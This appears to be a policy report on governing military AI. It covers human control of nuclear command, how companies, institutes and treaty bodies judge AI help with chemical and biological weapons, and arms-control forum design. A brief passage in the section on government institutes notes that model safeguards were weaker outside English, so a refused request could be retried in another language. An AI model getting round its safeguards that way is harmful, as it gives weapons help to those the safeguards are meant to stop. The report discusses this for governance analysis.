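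The nuclear powers' allies were much less hostile to this resolution than to the nuclear ban treaty. On the same day, 45 states voted against a resolution supporting that treaty, but only nine voted against resolution 80/23. At least 36 governments that rejected the ban, including Japan, therefore did not vote against human control. The two resolutions had almost equal support, with 119 votes for the ban and 118 for human control, so Mexico's approach reduced opposition without adding votes in favour.

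Non-aligned states were also divided. Of the nine opponents listed by the United Nations, Burundi, the Central African Republic and North Korea belong to the Non-Aligned Movement. Argentina, the remaining opponent, does not. India abstained. It told the committee that humans would take any decision to use nuclear weapons, but that the subject was complex, some concepts were unclear and no technology should be stigmatised as a whole.

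Iran, which abstained on the broader resolution on military AI, voted for this one in committee and praised Mexico's initiative. It has drones but no nuclear weapons, and governments generally find it easier to support limits on weapons they don't have. The same could be true of many of the 118.

### Who made the norm, and what does it mean?

Some nuclear-armed states took the first steps to limit AI in nuclear command. In January 2021, an American government commission recommended that the United States affirm that only humans can authorise nuclear use, and seek the same from other states. Britain promised human political control of its weapons in June 2022. That August, Britain, France and the United States jointly made a similar commitment in a paper for the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference. They may have wanted to reassure the non-nuclear states there, but they wrote the commitment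 themselves.

President Biden and President Xi added their statement in Lima on 16 November 2024. It was important because it included China, and because two rivals had agreed on something about nuclear weapons when they agreed on very little. But it was only a single sentence in the two governments' accounts of a meeting, with no definitions or plan for follow-up.

The promises sound alike but cover different things.

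| Source | What humans are to control |
|---|---|
| Britain, France and the United States, 2022 | "All actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| China and the United States, 2024 | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| General Assembly, 2025 | Command, control and communications systems |
| India, 2025 and 2026 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| United States, 2026 | "Informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |

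The Chinese-American statement reserves the leader's final decision for a human. It would not have required a human in Petrov's job, because Petrov only informed the people who would decide. The three-power promise of 2022 would probably cover that work, and the General Assembly's demand clearly does. The norm therefore came from small-group diplomacy, and the General Assembly applied a broad version of it to all nine nuclear-armed states and asked them to publish their policies.

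Neither route has defined human control, including how long a person must have to decide, what that person must be able to see, and whether approving a machine's recommendation is enough. The American phrase "human in the loop" is only a little more precise. The Arms Control Association traces it to a 2012 Pentagon definition that requires an operator to select and authorise specific targets. A president with six minutes to choose from a list of counterstrikes prepared by software would arguably meet that standard, which is why Kimball considers the principle necessary but insufficient.

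Outsiders could not check compliance with any of these promises. Satellites can photograph missile silos but not software. An inspector who read the code would still need to know how officers use it in practice, and no nuclear-armed state is likely to let a foreigner find out. The Chinese and American governments cannot verify each other's promise either, so the small group's only advantage here is whatever its members' intelligence services can learn.

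Kimball proposes more concrete rules. AI used for early warning should stay physically disconnected from launch systems, and software should not select targets for nuclear war plans. Inspectors could check the separation more easily than the ban on target selection, but someone could connect the systems after they left. A person could also still pass on a false warning by telephone. Kimball would have nuclear-armed states report regularly to a standing group of government experts, which would build on the resolution's second paragraph. These reports could at least show whether two governments mean the same thing by "human control".

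### What followed in 2026

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference was the obvious place to use the resolution's third paragraph, which mentions treaty meetings. The five nuclear powers recognised by the treaty are all members. The conference ended in May without consensus for the third time in a row, so members agreed on no measures, on AI or anything else. Kimball reports that the five forced the removal of passages that would have committed them to begin disarmament negotiations, or even to pursue discussions urgently. The last draft referred to "constructive dialogue" instead. The United States said it had proposed talks among nuclear powers on transparency and reducing risks, but Kimball calls the offer vague.

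The United States, Russia and France included national policies in their reports around the time of the conference. The Trump administration promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases", which matters because a new president could have dropped Biden's policy. Russia's report contained its statement on human judgment, and France's repeated the 2022 commitment. The reports do part of what the Assembly had urged five months earlier, but the resolution probably did not cause them, since all three states had voted against it and the treaty conference gave them a separate reason to report. They also affirm human control without explaining how the states' forces carry it out, which was the harder part of the request.

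The effect on India is easier to see. India promised that humans would decide on nuclear use when it explained its abstention in November 2025, and it would not have needed to give that explanation without Mexico's text. The foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, repeated the promise at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in February 2026. *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI* (Ballawar, 2026) interprets the abstention as a demand for rules that respect the security of nuclear-armed states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That may be part of India's thinking, but its delegate in New York spoke of unclear concepts and stigma, not of the treaty.

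On 19 October 2026, India again told the First Committee that humans should take the decision, and acknowledged that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Its position had hardly changed in a year. Mexico had the agenda item it needed to bring a second resolution that autumn, but press reports do not make clear whether it put one to a vote. A Mexican diplomat did still warn about AI in nuclear systems at a forum just before the nuclear ban treaty's review conference, according to Karim's *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (2026).

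Since 1998, India has also sponsored a resolution on reducing nuclear danger, and it argues for taking nuclear weapons off high alert. This would deal with part of the problem without inspecting software. A leader whose missiles need hours to prepare cannot launch them within minutes of a false warning, whether the mistake came from a radar or a language model. Outsiders could check alert status more easily than code, at least for land-based missiles stored apart from their warheads.

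The General Assembly adopted that resolution in December 2025 by 117 votes to 50, with 11 abstentions. It had almost as many supporters as Mexico's text but more than five times as many opponents. Some of the 50 may object to the sponsorship of India, which built its nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But taking missiles off alert would also require nuclear-armed states to change how their forces operate, while most of them can promise human control without such changes.

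## Who decides which AI systems pose a chemical or biological weapons risk?

Companies and universities own most of the AI that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, and they largely judge for themselves how dangerous it is. Nuclear-armed governments, by contrast, run their own command systems. Nearly every state has joined the treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons, but the members have never agreed on how to tell a dangerous model from a harmless one.

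### How a company decides

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised to write safety frameworks, which are internal rules for finding and reducing severe risks. A framework usually sets a threshold, the level of ability at which ordinary safeguards are no longer enough. Staff then test each new model against this threshold. They may ask the model expert-level questions, have specialists try to get dangerous help from it, or compare how well volunteers do on a task with and without it. Some companies also let a government institute test the model. If a model reaches the threshold or comes close, the company adds filters, restricts who can use certain functions and guards the model more closely against theft.

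In May 2025, Anthropic decided to apply stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4, which American and British government institutes had also tested. The company's framework required these safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* explains that Anthropic had not established whether the model crossed this line, but could no longer rule it out as it had for earlier models, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution. They included software that checks conversations as they happen and blocks a narrow range of weapons-related help. In one planning exercise, people using the model scored about 2.5 times as high as people who had only the internet.

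Anthropic acted cautiously in this case and published more about its reasons than most governments would. But it also wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests and chose the safeguards, and it can revise all three. Another company with the same results could release its model with fewer restrictions.

Specialists also disagree about how much models help. The Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* reports that an American biodefence commission concluded in 2026 that language models can give "meaningful technical guidance" throughout the engineering of a pathogen. SecureBio and RAND, two American research organisations, studied transcripts from a 2025 laboratory trial in which models had failed to make novices more capable. They found that the models often gave wrong advice, according to a November 2026 edition of Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. Models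 have improved since that trial, and experienced scientists may benefit more from them than novices do. A company that sets a threshold on such evidence is also judging how much risk other people should bear.

The European Union has more influence over these judgements than most governments. Under its 2025 code of practice, companies with the most advanced models should assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks by default. Independent experts drafted the code after a year of consultation. Bruun and colleagues report that most major Western developers had signed it by January 2026, although Meta had refused and no Chinese company had joined. The code is voluntary, but it sets out how companies can comply with the EU's binding AI Act. As an EU member, Malta therefore has a way to influence a Californian model that Indonesia, with about 500 times as many people, lacks. Neither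 country has much influence over the Chinese developers of the best downloadable models.

### What the government institutes add

Britain and the United States set up institutes to test advanced models, mostly through voluntary agreements with the companies. In 2025 both governments dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute, whose priorities include chemical and biological weapons, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

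In November 2024 the United States launched an international network of these bodies. The founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Kenya and Singapore belong to the Non-Aligned Movement, and Kenya was the only founder that was not rich. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a Chinese-led report from the World Internet Conference, notes that the members work together on testing advanced models. In December 2025 they renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name fits its technical mandate, which is to improve how members measure what models can do. The members do not decide together which models are safe enough to release.

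Kenya's membership has some practical value because a US company might not think to test its models in Kiswahili. In a 2025 exercise, members tested models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, and found that safeguards were slightly weaker outside English. They tested for harms such as crime and breaches of privacy, not weapons expertise, but the finding matters for weapons too, since someone who gets a refusal in English can try again in another language.

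Membership in the network does not give Kenya the access that Britain has. The British institute employs its own specialists and negotiates directly with the companies. A government outside the network can read the published methods and use the British institute's free testing software on open-weight models. Such a government cannot test a closed model before release or see the most sensitive test questions, so it has to trust the company or a foreign institute about the models that worry specialists most.

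### The biological weapons talks

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, had 189 parties by August 2025. It bans biological weapons without listing technologies. *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) explains that the convention prohibits anything relevant to such weapons unless it is held for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that suit that purpose. A virus designed with AI for use as a weapon is therefore already illegal.

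The Convention has no inspectors to enforce the ban. Years of talks on a system for checking compliance collapsed in 2001, when the United States refused to support the result. The Convention now works much like what the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls a "gentleman's agreement". Its support unit has four staff. Since 2023, a working group open to all parties has been negotiating ways to strengthen it. Brazil chairs the group, which decides by consensus.

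When the BWC Working Group met in August 2026, its chair, Frederico Meyer, mentioned recent reports that scientists had used AI to design viruses not found in nature, and warned that technical abilities were outpacing governments' capacity to prevent misuse, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). But the measures in the group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (October 2025) do not name AI. They encourage parties to watch "emerging and converging technologies" and voluntarily share what they learn.

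Some delegates wanted the text to be "technology-agnostic" so that it would not go out of date, as CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) reports. This is reasonable, since the Convention has lasted fifty years partly because its drafters also avoided tying it to particular technologies. But such wording would also let governments adopt the whole package without agreeing to do anything about AI models.

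The package would at least create a place to discuss them. All parties would belong to a scientific review group, and a smaller committee of experts would write its reports. Temporary working groups could study particular subjects, presumably including AI. In August 2026, Niger proposed that the choice of experts should reflect "equitable geographical representation" rather than only take it into account. Many delegations supported this, and only the United States did not join the consensus.

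Developing countries have some leverage over the package because many of them want a second body, which would fund cooperation in peaceful biology, and delegates have linked the two bodies so closely that neither is likely to pass without the other. Non-aligned diplomats also did much of the drafting in August. India and Norway led the small group on sanctions and export restrictions, South Africa and Canada led the group on funding, Pakistan led the group on science, and Peru led the group on confidence-building. These states have more influence over this text than they have in most talks on military AI.

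The consensus rule has again allowed a few states to hold up agreement. In December 2024, Russia blocked a plan to adopt both bodies at a special conference in 2025. Russia and Iran, which is non-aligned, have also raised objections in recent sessions. By the end of the August session, delegates had provisionally agreed on 93.5% of the text, but they can withdraw that agreement if the whole report fails. The last session is due to open on 7 December 2026, and small delegations may struggle to follow it. In August, five groups met in parallel on a single day, and some delegations had only one person available.

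President Trump proposed a different approach in September 2025, when he told the UN that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The Trench's *A very thin gruel indeed*, by a specialist on the treaty, found no official text of the proposal. Software could help compare laboratory declarations, disease reports and trade records. But Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that it cannot create a verification regime that the parties have not agreed to. It would also have little to compare, because only 113 parties submitted their yearly declarations in 2024. If an American model flagged a government as suspicious, that government would want to know who had built the model and who could check its reasoning.

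The working group's draft leaves verification to another group, which might not report until the review conference in 2032. In February 2026 the United States wanted that group to focus on the ban on making or keeping biological weapons and the duty to get rid of existing ones. Others wanted it to also check whether states were keeping their promise to share technology.

### The chemical weapons body

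The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, has inspectors, a laboratory and 193 member states. It also began work on AI earlier. In April 2024 its officials met IBM, Google DeepMind and other organisations, according to the AiXist Consortium (2025), a campaigning group. Morocco co-hosted a global conference on AI and the Chemical Weapons Convention in Rabat that October.

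A group of 15 experts under the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board began studying AI in January 2025. They considered what it makes newly possible in chemistry, how the OPCW could use it and what signs might reveal misuse. Experts from Australia, Austria, South Africa and South Korea led the four subgroups (OPCW, 2026). The group held its second meeting in Shanghai, at an AI centre for China and the other BRICS countries (OPCW, *Summary of the Second Meeting*, 2025). It finished its report of more than 120 pages in March 2026.

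This group drew on people from more regions than any single company's safety team is likely to. Its work is the closest thing to an international scientific assessment of AI and chemical weapons, but the group can only advise. The OPCW, which can inspect chemical plants, has no authority to inspect a model or tell a developer where to set a threshold. Member states can outvote a few objectors on ordinary decisions, but giving the OPCW these powers would probably require a treaty amendment, which any single party can block by voting against it.

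Developing countries have so far gained more from the OPCW's work on using AI than from any say over risky models. OPCW (2025) reports that participants in Rabat stressed that the benefits should reach all regions and help developing members carry out the treaty. The organisation already trains chemists and customs officers from these countries. Similar courses could teach officials to use AI to spot suspicious shipments, though not to test a company's newest model.

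### Security against access

Both treaties rest on a bargain in which states give up the weapons and keep access to the science. Under Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention, parties undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention more specifically bars parties from maintaining restrictions among themselves that are incompatible with the treaty and would impede peaceful trade in chemicals.

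The main supplier group in this field is the Australia Group. Fifteen countries and the European Commission formed it in 1985 after Iraq used chemical weapons made partly with materials from Western companies. Its members, now 42 countries and the EU, agree on lists of chemicals, germs and equipment whose export requires a licence, and they tell each other when they refuse a licence. Other members are then expected to consult before selling the same item to the same buyer. India, which joined in 2018, is the only member that also belongs to the Non-Aligned Movement.

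Many non-aligned governments regard this as discrimination. They argue that a country that has joined the treaties and complied with them should not need a private club's approval, and that refusing a licence for peaceful goods violates Article X. The history of the chemical treaty supports their argument. In August 1992, as governments were finishing that treaty, Australia said on the group's behalf that members would review their controls with the aim of removing them for parties in full compliance. The group still maintains its control lists more than thirty years later.

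The suppliers reply that they have a duty under the same treaties not to help anyone make these weapons. They also say that a licence requirement is not a ban, and that signing a treaty does not prove a state's good faith. The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran the largest secret germ weapons programme in history. Syria used chemical weapons after joining the chemical treaty in 2013.

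The agreed texts support both sides. Earlier review conferences said that parties should not use the ban on helping others as grounds for restricting peaceful transfers, but they also called for effective export controls. According to Shearer, Vahey and colleagues, each party has to interpret for itself what Article X requires. In August 2026, delegates agreed on a paragraph about restrictions by recalling what those conferences had said, which let both sides keep their interpretations.

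The suppliers are right that someone must be able to refuse a sale. The complaint is stronger on procedure, because a laboratory in Tehran or Kampala may never learn why a supplier refused it and has no neutral body to appeal to. Publishing the reasons for a refusal and giving the laboratory a right of reply would improve the procedure without forcing anyone to sell.

China has taken the dispute to the General Assembly. In 2021 it sponsored a resolution on peaceful uses of technology that urged states to drop restrictions incompatible with their treaty obligations, and it sponsored another in 2022. The first passed, though fewer than half of the UN's members voted for it and most Western governments voted against it. Many developing countries evidently did not want to choose between pressing their complaint about export controls and protecting their relations with the countries that sell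 them equipment.

### From laboratory equipment to models

The Australia Group's lists already include some machines that make DNA, and in 2021 members added certain software for them. But the group exempts public-domain information and basic scientific research, so a university that openly publishes a biological model may fall outside the controls. The same dispute is spreading to AI, and the Chinese-led report criticises export controls on technology in general.

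The problem extends beyond chatbots to biological design tools, which learn from data about genes or proteins and propose new ones. Samuel King and colleagues used such models to design complete viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory, according to an August 2026 edition of Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. A mixture of them overcame bacteria that had become resistant to a natural virus. This could matter a great deal in countries where common antibiotics are failing. The developers of the underlying models had trained them without data on viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. This was probably wise, but a few scientists made the choice for everyone.

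A dangerous design produced by an AI model is harmless until someone makes it, so companies that sell synthetic DNA can also screen for threats. Many compare orders with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. The United States imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA in the autumn of 2026, and biosecurity experts gave them cautious praise. Such checks could stop a dangerous order whichever model helped to design it, including an open-weight model that no company can recall. They could also delay honest scientists. A new laboratory in Niamey is harder to verify than a well-known university in Boston, so it may have to wait for DNA or go without.

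Companies' filters could create a similar inequality. A filter may flag a vaccine researcher's question as suspicious, and the company then has to decide whether to make an exception. Large institutions can negotiate access more easily than small public health laboratories. Article X gives those laboratories little help because it binds governments, not software companies. If a government ordered the restriction, however, other parties to the treaty could object that the government was hampering peaceful research.

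India is well placed to propose a compromise, since it belongs to both the Non-Aligned Movement and the Australia Group. In December 2025 it hosted delegates from more than 80 countries for a conference on biosecurity in the Global South. There, its foreign minister promoted a framework for national controls that covers dangerous germs, training and risky research, according to Asianet Newsable's *Biggest gap in bioweapons governance is 'international situation'*. Suppliers could treat a laboratory's supervision under such a framework as evidence of good faith, both when selling DNA and when giving access to AI models. India has not proposed this, but it would give a laboratory in Niamey a way to qualify for both.

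### What has to stay secret

Companies and institutes have good reason to keep some of their evidence secret. A list of dangerous questions that a model answers correctly would help an attacker, and so would a reliable way around the model's filters. This material should not go to all 189 delegations in the treaty talks, because every additional reader adds a chance of a leak and some of the governments may want the weapons themselves.

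Much of the information outsiders need to judge a company's decision is safe to publish, including its threshold, the general kinds of test it used, the number of participants, the scores, any disagreement among the testers, and how often its filters block legitimate scientists. Anthropic published some of this in 2025. Withholding the rest may protect the company from embarrassment as much as it protects the public.

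Outsiders could also check the secret part indirectly, as the OPCW already does something similar with chemical samples. It sends portions of a sample to at least two approved laboratories, which analyse them separately. The approved laboratories include some in China, India and Singapore, and to stay approved they must keep passing tests to which the OPCW knows the answers. For AI, two teams from different regions could run the same sealed tests on a model and release only their scores. The organisers could sometimes give the teams a model with known abilities to check that they report these correctly. This would require the developer's cooperation and a few cleared specialists, but not a worldwide body or a new treaty.

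The choice of specialists would be contentious. Under the biological weapons working group's draft, scientific advisers would act as individuals rather than for their governments and would declare conflicts of interest. In August 2026, delegates had not agreed what should happen to an adviser who hid a conflict. But the advisers could start work without secret information. In a trial in Trieste in February 2024, 38 experts from 32 countries discussed what AI meant for the Biological Weapons Convention and produced a sample report, according to the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies.

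Experts can agree on a model's test score and still disagree about how much risk is acceptable. That depends on how people weigh a small chance of an epidemic against better medicines, and on who would suffer if the company that built the model misjudged the risk. Ghana's health ministry, for example, can give its view on this without seeing the model's dangerous answers, but no company or government is obliged to ask for it.

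## Do forums open to all produce weaker arms control?

Consulting every government with a stake takes time and gives more of them a chance to object. Some officials therefore think that the few states that own a weapon have to negotiate serious limits on it first. Russia made a similar argument when it opposed Mexico's resolution on AI in nuclear command. If this view is right, every seat that less-resourced states win would weaken the resulting rules, and they would have to choose between having a say and getting stronger rules.

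### The case for a small room

A small group can reach agreement by dropping the hardest part of a problem. In early 1963 the Soviet Union and the United States disagreed over how to verify a ban on all nuclear tests. Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) recounts that Khrushchev had offered three on-site inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a number. That summer they and Britain took about ten days to agree on a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspectors. In a forum of a hundred governments, several would probably have held out for the full ban.

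Secrecy also makes agreement easier. To limit software that interprets radar signals, two governments might have to tell each other how often their own software is wrong, a figure neither would give to 128 delegations. An official can also suggest a concession in private and withdraw it without causing a dispute at home.

Specialists who know the weapons can write definitions precise enough for an inspector to use. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The SS-20, a banned Soviet missile, looked the same from the outside as the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes the solution, a detector that distinguished them by the neutrons their warheads emitted.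 A diplomat from a country without missiles could have added little to the detector's design.

Armed states can also punish each other for cheating. If one side builds banned missiles, the other can build its own. States without the means to build missiles, such as Tonga, cannot make that threat.

### Why easy treaties have good records

Punishment matters most when a treaty requires a lot of its members. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) took issue with scholars who had found that states nearly always keep their treaties, even without enforcement. They compared this to judging school orchestras by counting wrong notes. An orchestra that rehearses less can make as few mistakes as before by playing easier pieces, and governments can keep an excellent record by signing treaties that require little of them. They argued that the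 better measure is depth, meaning how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100%, and cheating becomes more tempting as the agreed cuts grow. A threat to suspend the deal for two periods is enough to deter cheating on a cut of 5%, but even a threat to end the deal forever cannot deter it on a cut of more than about 37%. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the same logic applies to weapons, because the more an army gives up, the more it can gain by secretly keeping some.

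Their arms control examples don't favour small groups, though. The 1972 interim agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze the number of American and Soviet launchers for long-range land-based missiles, but let both sides add submarine missiles and improve what they had. The 1979 follow-up let their nuclear stockpiles grow by 50 to 70%. Both deals were shallow, even though only two governments had to agree to them. Downs and colleagues count three later treaties as deeper: the INF Treaty, the 1991 START treaty, which cut strategic warheads by about 40%, and the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which 22 states negotiated. They have doubts even about these three, because the Soviet system, which might otherwise have kept arming, soon ceased to exist.

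The same three researchers argued in 1998 that organisations that start small tend to become deeper than those that start large. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, explains the reasoning with an example in which eleven states pollute the same water. They vote on one limit for everybody, so the state in the middle of the range from cleanest to dirtiest decides. If all eleven vote, the sixth-cleanest state decides. If only the five cleanest negotiate, the third-cleanest decides, and the limit is much stricter. They can admit the others later, when those states are ready to accept it.

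Something similar may happen in trade. Chacha and Nussipov argue in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* that members of large founding groups want things too different for deep cooperation, but they expect this problem to disappear in follow-up deals.

### When extra members cost nothing

Gilligan shows that the eleven-state result depends on every state having to accept the same limit. If each state can have its own limit, two committed states can attract a reluctant third by letting it make a smaller cut, and they still benefit. They do not have to pollute more themselves, because the third state wants to protect its own emissions and does not want theirs to rise.

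In one of Gilligan's worked examples, four states would each emit 1 unit without a treaty and a fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. A treaty among the four cuts the total to about 3.5, and one that includes the fifth cuts it to about 2.2. The fifth state reduces its emissions by only a third, but that makes the treaty more valuable to the others, and three of them accept much deeper cuts than they otherwise would.

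The model makes inclusion look easier than it is. The fifth state would be better off staying out and benefiting from the others' cuts without making its own. It joins only because Gilligan assumes that the treaty takes effect only if every invited state accepts. Most real treaties can take effect without some of the states they need.

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, looked at more than 200 global environmental treaties. Fewer states ratified treaties with specific obligations, as Downs and colleagues would expect. Monitoring and enforcement had no significant effect on ratification, and offers of assistance raised it substantially. The sample contains only treaties that negotiators finished, so the hardest problems may be missing from it, and environmental inspections expose fewer secrets than weapons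 inspections do. Still, the results give little support to the idea that inspections by themselves deter states from joining.

Weapons treaties can also set different limits for different members. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty allowed Britain and the United States more battleship tonnage than Japan, and Japan more than France and Italy. The Non-Proliferation Treaty sets separate duties for nuclear powers, an arrangement that non-aligned states have long resented.

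Tailoring also has practical drawbacks. Thompson and Verdier point out in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* that a single agreement wastes incentives, because it offers the same terms to states that find compliance easy and states that find it hard. Separate agreements fit better, but governments have to negotiate many of them. Some rules also cannot sensibly vary between states. The United States and Kenya could have different reporting duties for military AI, but a rule that a human must approve attacks on people would mean little if each army had its own version.

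### Counting vetoes

Consensus creates a more direct problem for large forums. Suppose each state independently has a 1% chance of blocking a text. The chance that no state blocks it is 0.99⁹, or about 91%, with nine states, and 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28%, with the 128 parties to the Weapons Convention. The larger forum would therefore fail most of the time, even if no state were especially difficult.

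But states do not object independently. Suppose that three major powers share an objection and that there is a 50% chance they will act on it. If no other state ever blocks, a text has a 50% chance of adoption in a forum of either nine or 128 states, provided that all three powers sit in both. If every other state has a one-in-a-thousand chance of blocking, the text still has about a 50% chance among nine states and 44% among 128. Reducing the forum from 128 states to nine therefore raises the chance by about six percentage points, whereas persuading the three powers would raise the larger forum's chance from 44% to 88%.

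This result depends on the other states rarely blocking a text. If each had a 1% chance of blocking, the text would succeed 47% of the time in the small forum and 14% in the large one. There is no good count of how often small states have blocked weapons texts on their own, but the best-known objectors have been large states. India blocked the nuclear test ban in 1996, and Russia blocked the plan to strengthen the biological weapons treaty in 2024.

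The November 2026 conference on autonomous weapons resembled the case of the three powers. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) and Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters, both name the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding commitments. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian article that relays The Guardian, lists those three and Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye as preferring a non-binding agreement. It also describes European and NATO states as supporting a new protocol or open to one, and China and Iran as open to one. Some governments therefore seem to have been in both groups.

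Suppose the hosts had invited only nine states with a large military stake in the technology, perhaps Britain, China, France, India, Israel, Russia, South Korea, Türkiye and the United States. Seven of them appear on one of those lists of reluctant states, and an eighth, India, had asked in September for more time. Brazil, Ireland and Mexico would have been left out. The nine might have agreed on something useful, such as exchanging information about accidents, but they would have been less likely than the full conference to agree on a binding treaty.

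Excluding governments did not help in November either. The conference kept several states that are not parties to the Weapons Convention out of the negotiations, and Egypt's delegation shouted at the president about it on the last day, Antena 3 reports. The delay came from Russia, a full participant, whose procedural objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings early in the week, according to The News International. The subject also came up in bilateral talks that week. The American delegation said that Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons, but Washington remained reluctant to accept a binding treaty.

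### Four features of a negotiation

People who call a forum too big may be objecting to the number of states, the rule for blocking a text, the range of subjects, or the lack of technical detail. These features often occur together, but past agreements show that they don't have to.

| Agreement | States that negotiated it | How they agreed | Subject | Technical detail and checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
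| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | 5 | All had to agree | Large warships | Limits on tonnage and guns; no inspectors |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | About 25 | Consensus | All biological weapons | No list of agents; no inspectors |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | 2 | Both had to agree | Missiles of certain ranges | Detailed definitions; intrusive inspections |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | About 40 | Consensus | All chemical weapons | Lists of chemicals; declarations; inspections |
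| Landmine treaty, 1997 | About 90 | Two-thirds vote if needed | One kind of weapon | Destruction deadlines and reports; no inspectors |
| Chinese-American statement on nuclear use, 2024 | 2 | Both had to agree | One decision | One sentence; no definitions |

The INF Treaty and the Chinese-American statement each needed only two governments to agree, but inspectors entered missile bases under the treaty, while the statement did not define its terms.

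The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best evidence that a treaty open to all states can be strict. Its members must declare any chemical weapons and many of their chemical plants, and OPCW inspectors check these declarations. They oversaw the destruction of about 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons, which ended in 2023 when the United States destroyed the last of its stock. A member can also demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the OPCW's 41-state council can block it only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. No member has yet used this right, perhaps for fear of retaliation or of finding nothing.

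This was easier for chemical weapons than it would be for AI. Vaynman and Volpe note in *Dual Use Deception* that chemical weapons had a narrow role in armed forces, so inspectors would learn little about the rest of an army. Chemical companies had more to hide, and they pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets.

About 40 states negotiated the chemical treaty's text, after the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1990 to stop making the weapons and destroy most of their stocks. The treaty is therefore stronger evidence that nearly every state can join a strict agreement than that nearly every state can help write one. Its inspectors are also better at checking a government's declarations than at finding hidden weapons. Less than six months after the OPCW confirmed in 2017 that Russia had destroyed its declared stock, a Soviet-designed nerve agent poisoned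 a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

The OPCW also shows how much the decision rule matters. In November 2017 Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution to keep a team that was identifying who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The following June the treaty's members voted 82 to 24 to give the OPCW a similar task. The treaty has more than 190 members and the Council has 15, but the larger forum was able to act because no member had a veto.

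American and Russian treaties did far more to limit nuclear arsenals than anything the General Assembly adopted, but they have not lasted. Either side can end a two-member treaty by leaving, as the United States did with the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. START II, signed in 1993, never took effect. New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Its inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

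The five naval powers of 1922 had trouble with cheating. They did not agree to any inspections, and Vaynman and Volpe think intelligence services could check compliance because warships looked so different from merchant ships. But an observer who recognises a warship does not necessarily know its weight. Downs and colleagues report that the Japanese cruiser Atago and an Italian ship were each 20% over their announced size. They also cite Robert Kaufman's finding that the United States missed most of Japan's violations.

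Relations between the major powers seem to explain the strength of arms control better than the number of states negotiating does. Edelman (2021), in *Arms Control*, writes that many specialists look back on 1988 to 1998 as a golden era. Moscow and Washington were getting on unusually well in those years, and negotiators finished START between two states, the treaty on conventional forces in Europe among 22, and the chemical weapons treaty among about 40. An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, lists five mistaken arguments about arms control, one of which is that only bilateral talks, or only multilateral talks, can work.

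### What inspectors of military AI would have to see

Vaynman and Volpe studied how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses of 24 military technologies, and how widely armies and businesses use each one. Long-range missiles suit arms control because a silo is easy to recognise and inspecting one reveals little about tanks or factories. Nuclear fuel plants look the same whether their product is for electricity or bombs, but they are isolated enough for states to let inspectors in. Drones and cyber weapons are hard to tell from civilian technology, and an inspection close enough to distinguish them could expose too much other information. Vaynman and Volpe found almost no arms control agreements on such technologies.

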